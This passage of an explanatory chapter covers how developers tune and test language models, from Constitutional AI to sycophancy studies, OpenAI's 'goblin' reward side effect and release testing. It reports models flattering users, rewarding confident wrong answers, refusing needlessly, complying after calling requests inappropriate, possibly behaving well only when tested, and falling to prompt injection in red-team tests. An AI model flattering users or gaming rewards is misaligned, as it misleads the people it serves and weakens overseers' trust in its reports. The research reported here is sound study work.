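Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's judgements based on written principles. The team started with assistants tuned on human feedback for helpfulness only. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers, and the team used those judgements for reinforcement learning. Reward models trained this way were competitive with those trained on human labels. The method also taught assistants to explain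 their refusals, which addressed the problem of evasive replies in the earlier study.

Lower cost was another reason to have language models rank answers instead of people. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a model does this for a tenth of the price. Anthropic later adapted the method for character training, in which Claude ranks its own answers by how well they show a chosen trait.

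OpenAI developed deliberative alignment in 2024 for models that reason before they answer. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain that this method trains a model to base its reasoning on the safety policy relevant to the request. A reward model with access to the policies selects good examples for supervised fine-tuning and then scores answers during reinforcement learning. When asked the Ponzi question, a model trained this way can work out whether a policy on fraud rules out an explanation or only practical help.

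Experiments on smaller models support teaching reasons. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), models that had learned to reflect on safety before answering complied with more harmless requests that looked harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusals, on the reasons for them, and on both. The models trained only on reasons had the lowest rate of needless refusals, with both 256 and 2,048 safety examples. A stock refusal may teach a model to react to alarming words, while a reason gives it more information about which requests are harmful. These results come from research models, so the size of the effect may differ in a flagship model.

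OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Earlier training had mostly taught its models to choose between answering fully and refusing. Training for safe completions rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. For the Ponzi question, that could mean explaining how the money moves and how to recognise the fraud while leaving out advice on forging account statements. This approach relies less on guessing the user's intent, which the prompt often doesn't make clear, and it gives more customers a useful answer. A partial answer may still help a fraudster or leave out what a fraud investigator needs.

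Each of these methods depends on a written specification of how the model should behave, and developers now use such specifications to generate rewards for much more than safety.

### Why training cannot guarantee safety

Spelda and Stritecky argue that preference tuning adapts a model to a use, such as following instructions, but cannot guarantee that the model is safe. A guarantee would require the judges' preferences to remove every unsafe ability the model acquired in its first training run. Judges make mistakes, reward models can learn the wrong pattern from those judgements, and nobody can list every harmful ability in advance.

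A reward model can also give a high score to an answer that is polite, fluent and wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked how American presidential elections work. Anthropic's staff wrote two responses by hand, one in which the assistant said it did not know and one that gave a confident account with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. Handwritten responses differ from the model-written text in the training data, but the example shows that a high score is weak evidence of honesty.

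Testing has a similar limit. Spelda and Stritecky compare testing a model to testing software, where the number of possible paths through a program quickly becomes too large to check. Testers try a sample of requests and use the results to predict how the model will behave on the rest. The prediction may be accurate, but it isn't proof, and it will be wrong if the model behaves well only when tested.

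Refusals can also be shallow. A model may learn the wording of a refusal while keeping the knowledge needed for the harmful answer and the tendency to give it. Meta's testers found that intermediate versions of Llama 2 called a request inappropriate and then carried it out. Meta reported fixing this in the latest versions.

Further training can weaken refusals even when the new examples are harmless. A company that adapts a model for customer service can weaken them by accident. The risk is greatest with published weights, which the original developer can't take back.

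Most refusal training and testing uses single answers or short conversations. In Meta's tests, models from several developers gave unsafe responses more often in multi-turn conversations than in response to single prompts. Tasks in which a model works for hours with software tools resemble the training examples even less. The model may take many steps that each look acceptable without ever receiving a request it should refuse, so a good score on a refusal test is little evidence of how it will behave on such a task.

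### Safeguards outside the model

Developers therefore add protections that do not depend on the model's judgement. The most common are classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Meta offered one, Llama Guard, with Llama 3. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, but the classifier uses computing time and can block legitimate requests. Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that classifiers trained on examples written to follow a safety policy make misuse harder. They also cite a formal result that no filter can catch every harmful output.

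Bai and colleagues tested a detector that measures how unusual a request is compared with ordinary requests for help. Given a random pair of requests, one harmful and one harmless, it ranked the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having seen any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94%. Such a detector may help against harms that nobody has listed, but it would also flag harmless requests that are unusual.

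Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. This is hard without damaging useful abilities, particularly in biology and computer security, where the same knowledge can protect people or hurt them. Developers also limit who can use the strongest capabilities, watch accounts for misuse, and restrict what a model can access through its tools. All these measures work best when the developer runs the model itself.

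### The dispute over RLHF as safety work

Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI because he cared about the long-term safety of AI, a decision he defends in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He regards training a model on people's judgements of its actions as the simplest plausible way to align it. He expected problems once people could no longer judge the results, but thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study those problems. Proposed remedies, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, use much of the same machinery. In 2017 many researchers thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, but the early projects showed that it was practical.

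The main objection is that work on RLHF made AI products sellable and sped up the race to build more powerful systems. One critic argued in reply to Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it removed a commercial obstacle by keeping the chatbot from saying embarrassing things. ChatGPT's success then led Google and Microsoft to compete, and the critic estimated that it drew roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. More competitors would also make the race harder to regulate.

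Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He also argued that holding back useful methods would have made later progress more sudden. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought human-level AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and neither had data that could settle the difference.

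The critic's best evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly after its launch in February 2023 and had apparently not been through RLHF. Others blamed poor training data, and no one in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. DeepSeek's results with R1 support the critic on one point, since scores on general requests rose sharply in the training round that introduced preference rewards. But those results can't show whether companies would have found preference tuning without safety researchers. If they would have, those researchers deserve less blame for the race and less credit for making chatbots safer.

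Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues focus mainly on whether feedback training achieves its stated aims. They accept that it has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety and ethics. They object that Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what harmlessness meant, and that asking which of two answers is "less harmful" accepts some harm from the start. They also ask whom a helpful model helps, since speakers of less common languages often get worse service. Their broadest argument draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who used the phrase "curse of flexibility" to describe how software can do so many things that nobody can fully specify what it should and should not do. A general-purpose chatbot has this problem to an extreme degree, and many of its harms depend on where and how people use it.

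The criticism of the comparisons is only partly right. In Meta's safety data, about two thirds of the pairs included at least one safe response, so choosing the less harmful one often meant choosing a safe answer. In the other third, the judges had to choose between two unsafe responses. Written policies have since made the definitions more specific, and a method that is insufficient alone can still prevent a great deal of harm. The broader argument is harder to answer, because a reward model scores conversations and not what happens in a school or hospital that relies on the chatbot, and because the company still writes the policy.

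Lambert's doubts are about what developers now want from RLHF. In the RLHF Book, he sees the growth of character training as the strongest sign that RLHF has moved away from its origins in alignment and become mainly a tool for improving performance. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, he recalls that his team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, similarly put capabilities before safety, even though the company was known for its interest in ethics. The team's trial models came with a warning that they could produce harmful text, but he was unsure whether that was enough.

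The best reply to Lambert is that a developer can use one method for both purposes. Meta used preference tuning to make Llama 2 more helpful and to reduce its harmful answers. Reducing needless refusals also serves customers as well as safety. His description may still fit how developers divide their effort today, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much of the post-training for their current flagship models is about safety, so outsiders cannot check.

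## Choosing what the tuning rewards

Policies on fraud or weapons cover only a small part of what people ask a chatbot. For everything else, the developer has to decide what makes one answer better than another and who or what will judge. Developers usually combine several reward signals. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. Users' approval is the signal most closely tied to revenue, but it can reward flattery.

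### Who or what can judge an answer

Suppose a user shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a café. She has added up one column of costs wrongly and forgotten a tax. The chatbot can point out both mistakes, or it can praise her courage and wish her luck.

A paid rater with no personal stake in the café can compare these answers using the company's instructions. Raters can judge almost any subject, including things no program can measure, such as whether an explanation is clear. But a rater with a few minutes for each pair may not notice the missing tax, and may choose the answer that reads better.

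Expert raters cost more and judge fewer answers than ordinary raters, so they are best used in fields such as medicine, law and accounting, where an ordinary rater can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one.

Collecting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes costs the developer almost nothing. The votes come from real requests, and users know better than any rater what they wanted. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who asks for advice about opening a café votes before she has opened it, so her vote reflects how the answer felt, not how the advice turned out.

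An AI judge can apply a behaviour specification to millions of answers. If the company adds a rule about correcting users' figures, the judge can score all the answers again without the company having to retrain human raters. Its scores can be wrong because the underlying model makes mistakes or because its instructions are poorly worded. Developers can also combine human and AI judgements. According to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

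A program can check the column of costs. This verifiable reward takes little compute, and praise doesn't affect it. But the program can't judge whether the user should leave her job, which is what most of the conversation is about.

### Adding the signals together

A simple way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

As before, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. The score from signal $i$ is $r_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the developer gives that signal. Developers can combine signals in more complicated ways, such as Llama 2's rule for switching between two reward models, but the sum is enough to show how a mix can go wrong.

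Take two invented answers to the café owner. The candid one scores 1.0 on the main signal, which stands for the company's considered view of quality, and 0.2 on user approval. The flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight 1 and user approval has weight $w$, the totals are

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 1.0 + 0.2w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.9w$$

The flattering answer wins when $0.7w$ is greater than 0.4, or when $w$ is above about 0.57. It can therefore win even when the main signal has the larger weight.

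Training shifts gradually from one answer to the other around that point. The last column of the table uses the ideal solution for RLHF from the first section, with $\beta = 0.1$ as the weight on the penalty for drift. It assumes that these are the only two answers and that the model was equally likely to give either before tuning.

| Weight on user approval | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering answer's share after tuning |
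|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 78% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 95% |

At a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still has the higher reward, but the model gives the flattering answer more than a third of the time. A developer who checks only which answer scores higher would miss this.

Two changes that are harmless on their own can also do damage together. With the weight on user approval at 0.5, the candid answer leads by 0.05. A developer might then add a third signal, with weight 1, for how well an answer suits the user's known tastes. If the candid answer scores 0.5 on this signal and the flattering one 0.6, the candid answer would win by 0.3 with the third signal but no user approval. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.05. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April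 2025, saying that several changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, had together weakened the primary reward signal.

An outsider who knows a company's weights cannot tell how much users' approval counts without also knowing the scales of the scores. If engineers recorded approval from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.06 would have the same effect as 0.6 had before.

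### Local user preference optimization

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had shown people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI had relied heavily on a signal distilled from their choices to train GPT-4o (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The method, as one person described it to the Journal, matches the reward model of ordinary RLHF, with users in place of contractors.

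Prerelease versions trained heavily on this signal showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning, but they did far better than staff expected on a public leaderboard where visitors vote for answers. ChatGPT's daily active users also rose. A person who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was a "wow" bump and not just a statistically significant one. The newspaper didn't publish its size.

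Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users. OpenAI has since said that it adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. But when Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on the leaderboard, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

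Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, so outsiders can't check how much of the growth came from LUPO. Use could plausibly have risen while capability test scores stayed flat, though, since tuning had hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores either. Votes can still teach a model to get to the point faster or be more pleasant, and the commercial case for using them is strong because customers benefit from those improvements. But OpenAI could not have learned from the capability tests or the count of daily users how much of the appeal came from flattery.

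### Do human judges prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a preference for agreement in the company's own training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the human choice:

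$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

The value of $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the judges seem to care about that feature. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it wasn't trained on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

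Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer judges preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and judges also favoured truthful answers.

Even a six-point increase in an answer's chance of winning a comparison can matter after training. If agreement raises that chance from 50% to 56%, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this gap, and two answers that differ only in agreement start out equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal tuned model gives the agreeable answer about 92% of the time. In practice, answers differ in many ways at once, and the reward for truthfulness can outweigh the reward for agreement.

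The team tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception, and the possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeable reply higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

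Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They were not the users who had stated the false beliefs, so their mistakes came from failing to notice that a well-argued response was false, rather than from wanting to hear that they were right. More votes from similar people would not fully solve this, but experts or raters with time to check the facts might.

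Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers generated up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't have been the only source of its sycophancy.

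### New tests of the same explanation in 2026

A good answer should sometimes agree with the user, as when the café owner's sums are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated justified agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. They used an AI grader to judge both the user's claim and the response, after checking that the grader matched human labels in about 92% of cases.

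They examined three collections of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, the share in which it was less agreeable, and the difference between the two shares. The last column gives the same difference for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

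| Data | Who judged | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public voting site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they always prefer flattery. But a reward model could still learn from examples of justified agreement to reward agreement even when it isn't justified.

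The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to LUPO, because its voters were ordinary users choosing the answer they liked. They favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Their preference for agreement also grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The collections also differ in their questions and models, so the contrast can't be attributed to the voters alone. Still, it suggests that a developer should check users' votes separately before combining them with other judgements.

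*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined the stages of training in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, small models whose developers published a version after each stage. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how often it was too accommodating in personal advice.

The team compared three models on three tests, before and after preference tuning. In all nine comparisons, the version after supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned version's sycophancy score. Preference tuning raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Sycophancy can also rise during training with verifiable rewards. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions in 81.8% of cases after preference tuning and 93.5% after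 the later stage with verifiable rewards.

So a developer who audits only the preference data may overlook most of the problem. But these models learned from fixed collections of pairs, using direct preference optimisation or a close variant, so the results don't show what happens when a company repeatedly trains a flagship model on votes from its own users. The supervised examples may also contain answers from earlier preference-tuned models, so one generation's preferences could end up in the next generation's fine-tuning data.

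### Flattering advice and trust

Votes record what people like at the moment of reading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advice people like is also good for them. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions on average 47% more than the humans did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 51% of cases they said the writer was not at fault.

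The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read a dispute, imagined being one of the people in it and received a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

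In the live conversations, people who received support rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who received criticism, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 8% to 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on how people judged the dispute were larger when it was imagined. Those who received support felt 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

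The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In the live study, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts but instructed the other group's chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few friends or counsellors are that harsh. The experiment shows that people prefer endorsement to condemnation, but a company that wants to replace flattery needs to know whether people prefer endorsement to careful, sympathetic disagreement. Participants also only said they would return, which is weaker evidence than actual use.

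Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* in March 2026 under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and similar conclusions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone or telling participants that it came from an AI made no difference to the effect. These experiments strengthen the result but aren't an independent replication, since the same team ran them.

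It is dangerous for a developer to use approval and return visits as rewards. If flattery raises both of these commercial measures, the tuning will reward it even when it harms the user's relationships. The company's data may never show that harm, and the friend who is hurt may not be a customer.

### Training for warmth

A developer can also choose a pleasant manner without collecting any votes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects accuracy. They rewrote the chatbot's messages in 1,617 real conversations (3,667 message pairs) to be warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

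The team tested the models with 500 questions each on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the probability of an error by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with a rise of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them, so a developer would have had little warning of the added errors from those tests.

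The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew when users revealed something personal. It was 11.9 percentage points when a message expressed sadness, and 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London was the capital of France. A warm manner seems most appropriate with someone who is upset and mistaken, so developers have the strongest motive to add warmth where it reduces accuracy most.

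To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models were about as accurate as before, and sometimes more accurate. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently. The study used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference rewards, so it is evidence about warmth as a training goal, whichever method a company uses.

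*Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), with "can reduce accuracy" replacing the earlier title's "makes them less reliable". The more cautious wording is reasonable because the researchers rewrote the answers for warmth alone, whereas a company could reward warmth and accuracy together and reject warm answers that contain errors. It remains an open question whether that removes the conflict between warmth and accuracy in a flagship model, because the companies that train for warmth do not publish comparisons of this kind.

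### Flattery, engagement and dependence in the written specifications

A company can use a behaviour specification to resist what its users' votes reward. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject flattery in theirs. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models not to change their position just to agree with a user, and to give honest criticism when someone asks for comments on their work. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude not to flatter people or be sycophantic.

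Their approaches to engagement differ more. OpenAI ruled out its own revenue as an independent goal for the model. Anthropic asked Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It wanted people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because the conversation does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on dependence, asking the model to support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic proposed a general test of whether the person would, on reflection, approve of the reliance. For example, a programmer who only wants working code may be happy never to learn how to write it. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other sources of support. OpenAI's approach gives a judge more specific cases to match,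 while Anthropic's covers more situations but leaves more to the judge's interpretation.

Both companies also want their models to be pleasant to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's aim of an "empathetic" and "engaging" model and Anthropic's of a "warm relationship" with users. These aims are compatible with candour, as a good doctor shows. But they can affect training only after someone turns them into scores, and the specification doesn't set how heavily to weigh those scores relative to users' votes.

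### How a good value becomes a reward for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how this translation can go wrong. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still defined the value as agreeing with the user. Those for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

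The researchers used 20 such values to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. For each value, one copy learned from an AI judge that favoured it and another from a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite. Training for the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at six points.

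The average gap was only 0.3 points after ten steps and 3.0 after 1,000, so a quick trial run could have missed it. The team had searched for values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random produced effects in both directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is. A company can guard against it by giving the judge examples in which the supportive answer corrects the user, and by testing the grading instructions on claims known to be false.

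Better rewards wouldn't remove every cause of sycophancy. In another experiment, the team placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, as a chatbot's memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer that tests its rewards only without user profiles may underestimate how sycophantic its model is with regular customers.

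### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of small mythical creatures to a side effect of rewarding one personality.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning odd creatures asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and using such a word in a metaphor is harmless.

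The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, was meant to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful explained part of this. To explain the rest, staff used Codex to compare answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had wanted to reward playful language, but the signal unintentionally favoured one form of it.

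OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. But as mentions of the creatures became more frequent in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction. For example, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% with the instruction, they might double from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The model is the same in both cases, and training it on one kind of conversation can change its behaviour in others.

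Reusing the model's own answers probably spread the habit further. The reward made creatures more common in the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI then used some model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. By then the habit no longer depended on the reward that had started it.

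The evidence for this spread is strong but not conclusive. Goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, its reward was biased toward them, and they rose in parallel elsewhere, all of which fits the explanation. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the Nerdy reward, which would have measured how many of the goblins that reward caused.

Flattery could spread as the goblins did if a developer rewards a supportive manner for users who ask for it, assuming that everyone else will get the usual model. The café owner could then receive more praise without having chosen a supportive personality. Flattery would also be harder to find, since staff can count the word "goblin" but have to read an answer and know the facts to tell whether its praise is deserved.

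OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered such mentions from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already begun training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy option. For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

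## Testing a release candidate

A developer tests each release candidate to find faults such as the goblins before users do, and to learn whether it is better than the model it would replace. In May 2025 OpenAI described four kinds of test: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. It called only the safety evaluations "blocking", meaning a bad result could stop a release.

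### Offline evaluations

In an offline evaluation, staff run each version of the model on the same set of prompts, and a program, a person or another model scores the answers. These tests are easy to repeat. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model.

Pre-release tests cover only the faults that someone thought to include. In April 2025 OpenAI had researchers studying problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, and it has since added a test that does. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for GPT-5's reasoning version, where lower is better.

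Scoring can also hide a fault. Many tests record only a pass or a fail, so a reply that mentions the café owner's missing tax in its last line, after three paragraphs of praise, may pass. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) rated 8,830 answers from eight Gemini variants on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific a refusal was. Keough argues that pass/fail tests miss a range of behaviour in which a model puts the user's approval before accuracy.

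Longer answers can also score better without being more useful. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, awards points for each listed item that an answer includes, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this correction, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Sol's averaged 1,764, so the correction lowers GPT-5.5's score to 56.5 and raises Sol's to 57.0.

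Published scores are hard to compare across companies because they depend heavily on the test set-up. Reiter (2025) says that Alejandro Cuadron ran the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than the company had reported.

### Expert testers

Before launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI spend a long time talking to each new model in sessions that staff call "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec well and judge whether the answers feel helpful, respectful and in keeping with it. They can notice an overeager tone that no test set covers.

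A small group of testers can hold only a limited number of conversations, so they may miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000 and the testers hold 300, the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 26%. They also know they are testing, and they are unlikely to ask the model for help with a failing marriage or their life savings.

Testers' impressions are difficult to weigh against good scores. In April 2025 some testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in its A/B test liked it. Afterwards the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early and comment on them.

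### Safety evaluations and red teaming

In May 2025, the OpenAI tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, and checked whether its most advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In red teaming, staff and outsiders try to provoke failures.

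Red teaming is more demanding than a fixed list of prompts because the attacker can try repeatedly. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each of 100 independent attacks, it resists all of them only 37% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported tests in which the attacker could read each reply and adjust, and a model passed only if it resisted every attempt. The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

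Testing a model against malicious users reveals little about how it will behave with a lonely user who likes it too much. In May 2025 OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. By September 2026 it was also simulating long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, and checking every reply instead of only the last. Some tests of whether the model behaves as intended could by then also stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to go through such an evaluation before staff could use it internally.

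### An A/B test with 10,000 users

Once a candidate has passed its safety checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users. It then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between two answers and how they use the product.

Suppose 10,000 users each make one comparison between the new version and the old one, and 52% prefer the new version. The standard error, which measures how much this percentage would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

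$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

Here $p$ is the share who prefer the new version and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The standard error is half a percentage point, so the result is four standard errors above 50%. If users had no real preference, a gap this large in either direction would appear about once in 16,000 such tests.

Suppose the new version does serious harm to 0.07% of users, or about seven people in the test, for instance by encouraging a delusion. Even if the harm makes all seven switch their votes from the new version to the old one, the new version's share falls only from 52% to 51.93%, a drop of one seventh of the standard error. Some of the seven may well still vote for the version that harms them. At the same rate, the new version would seriously harm 350,000 people on a service with 500 million users.

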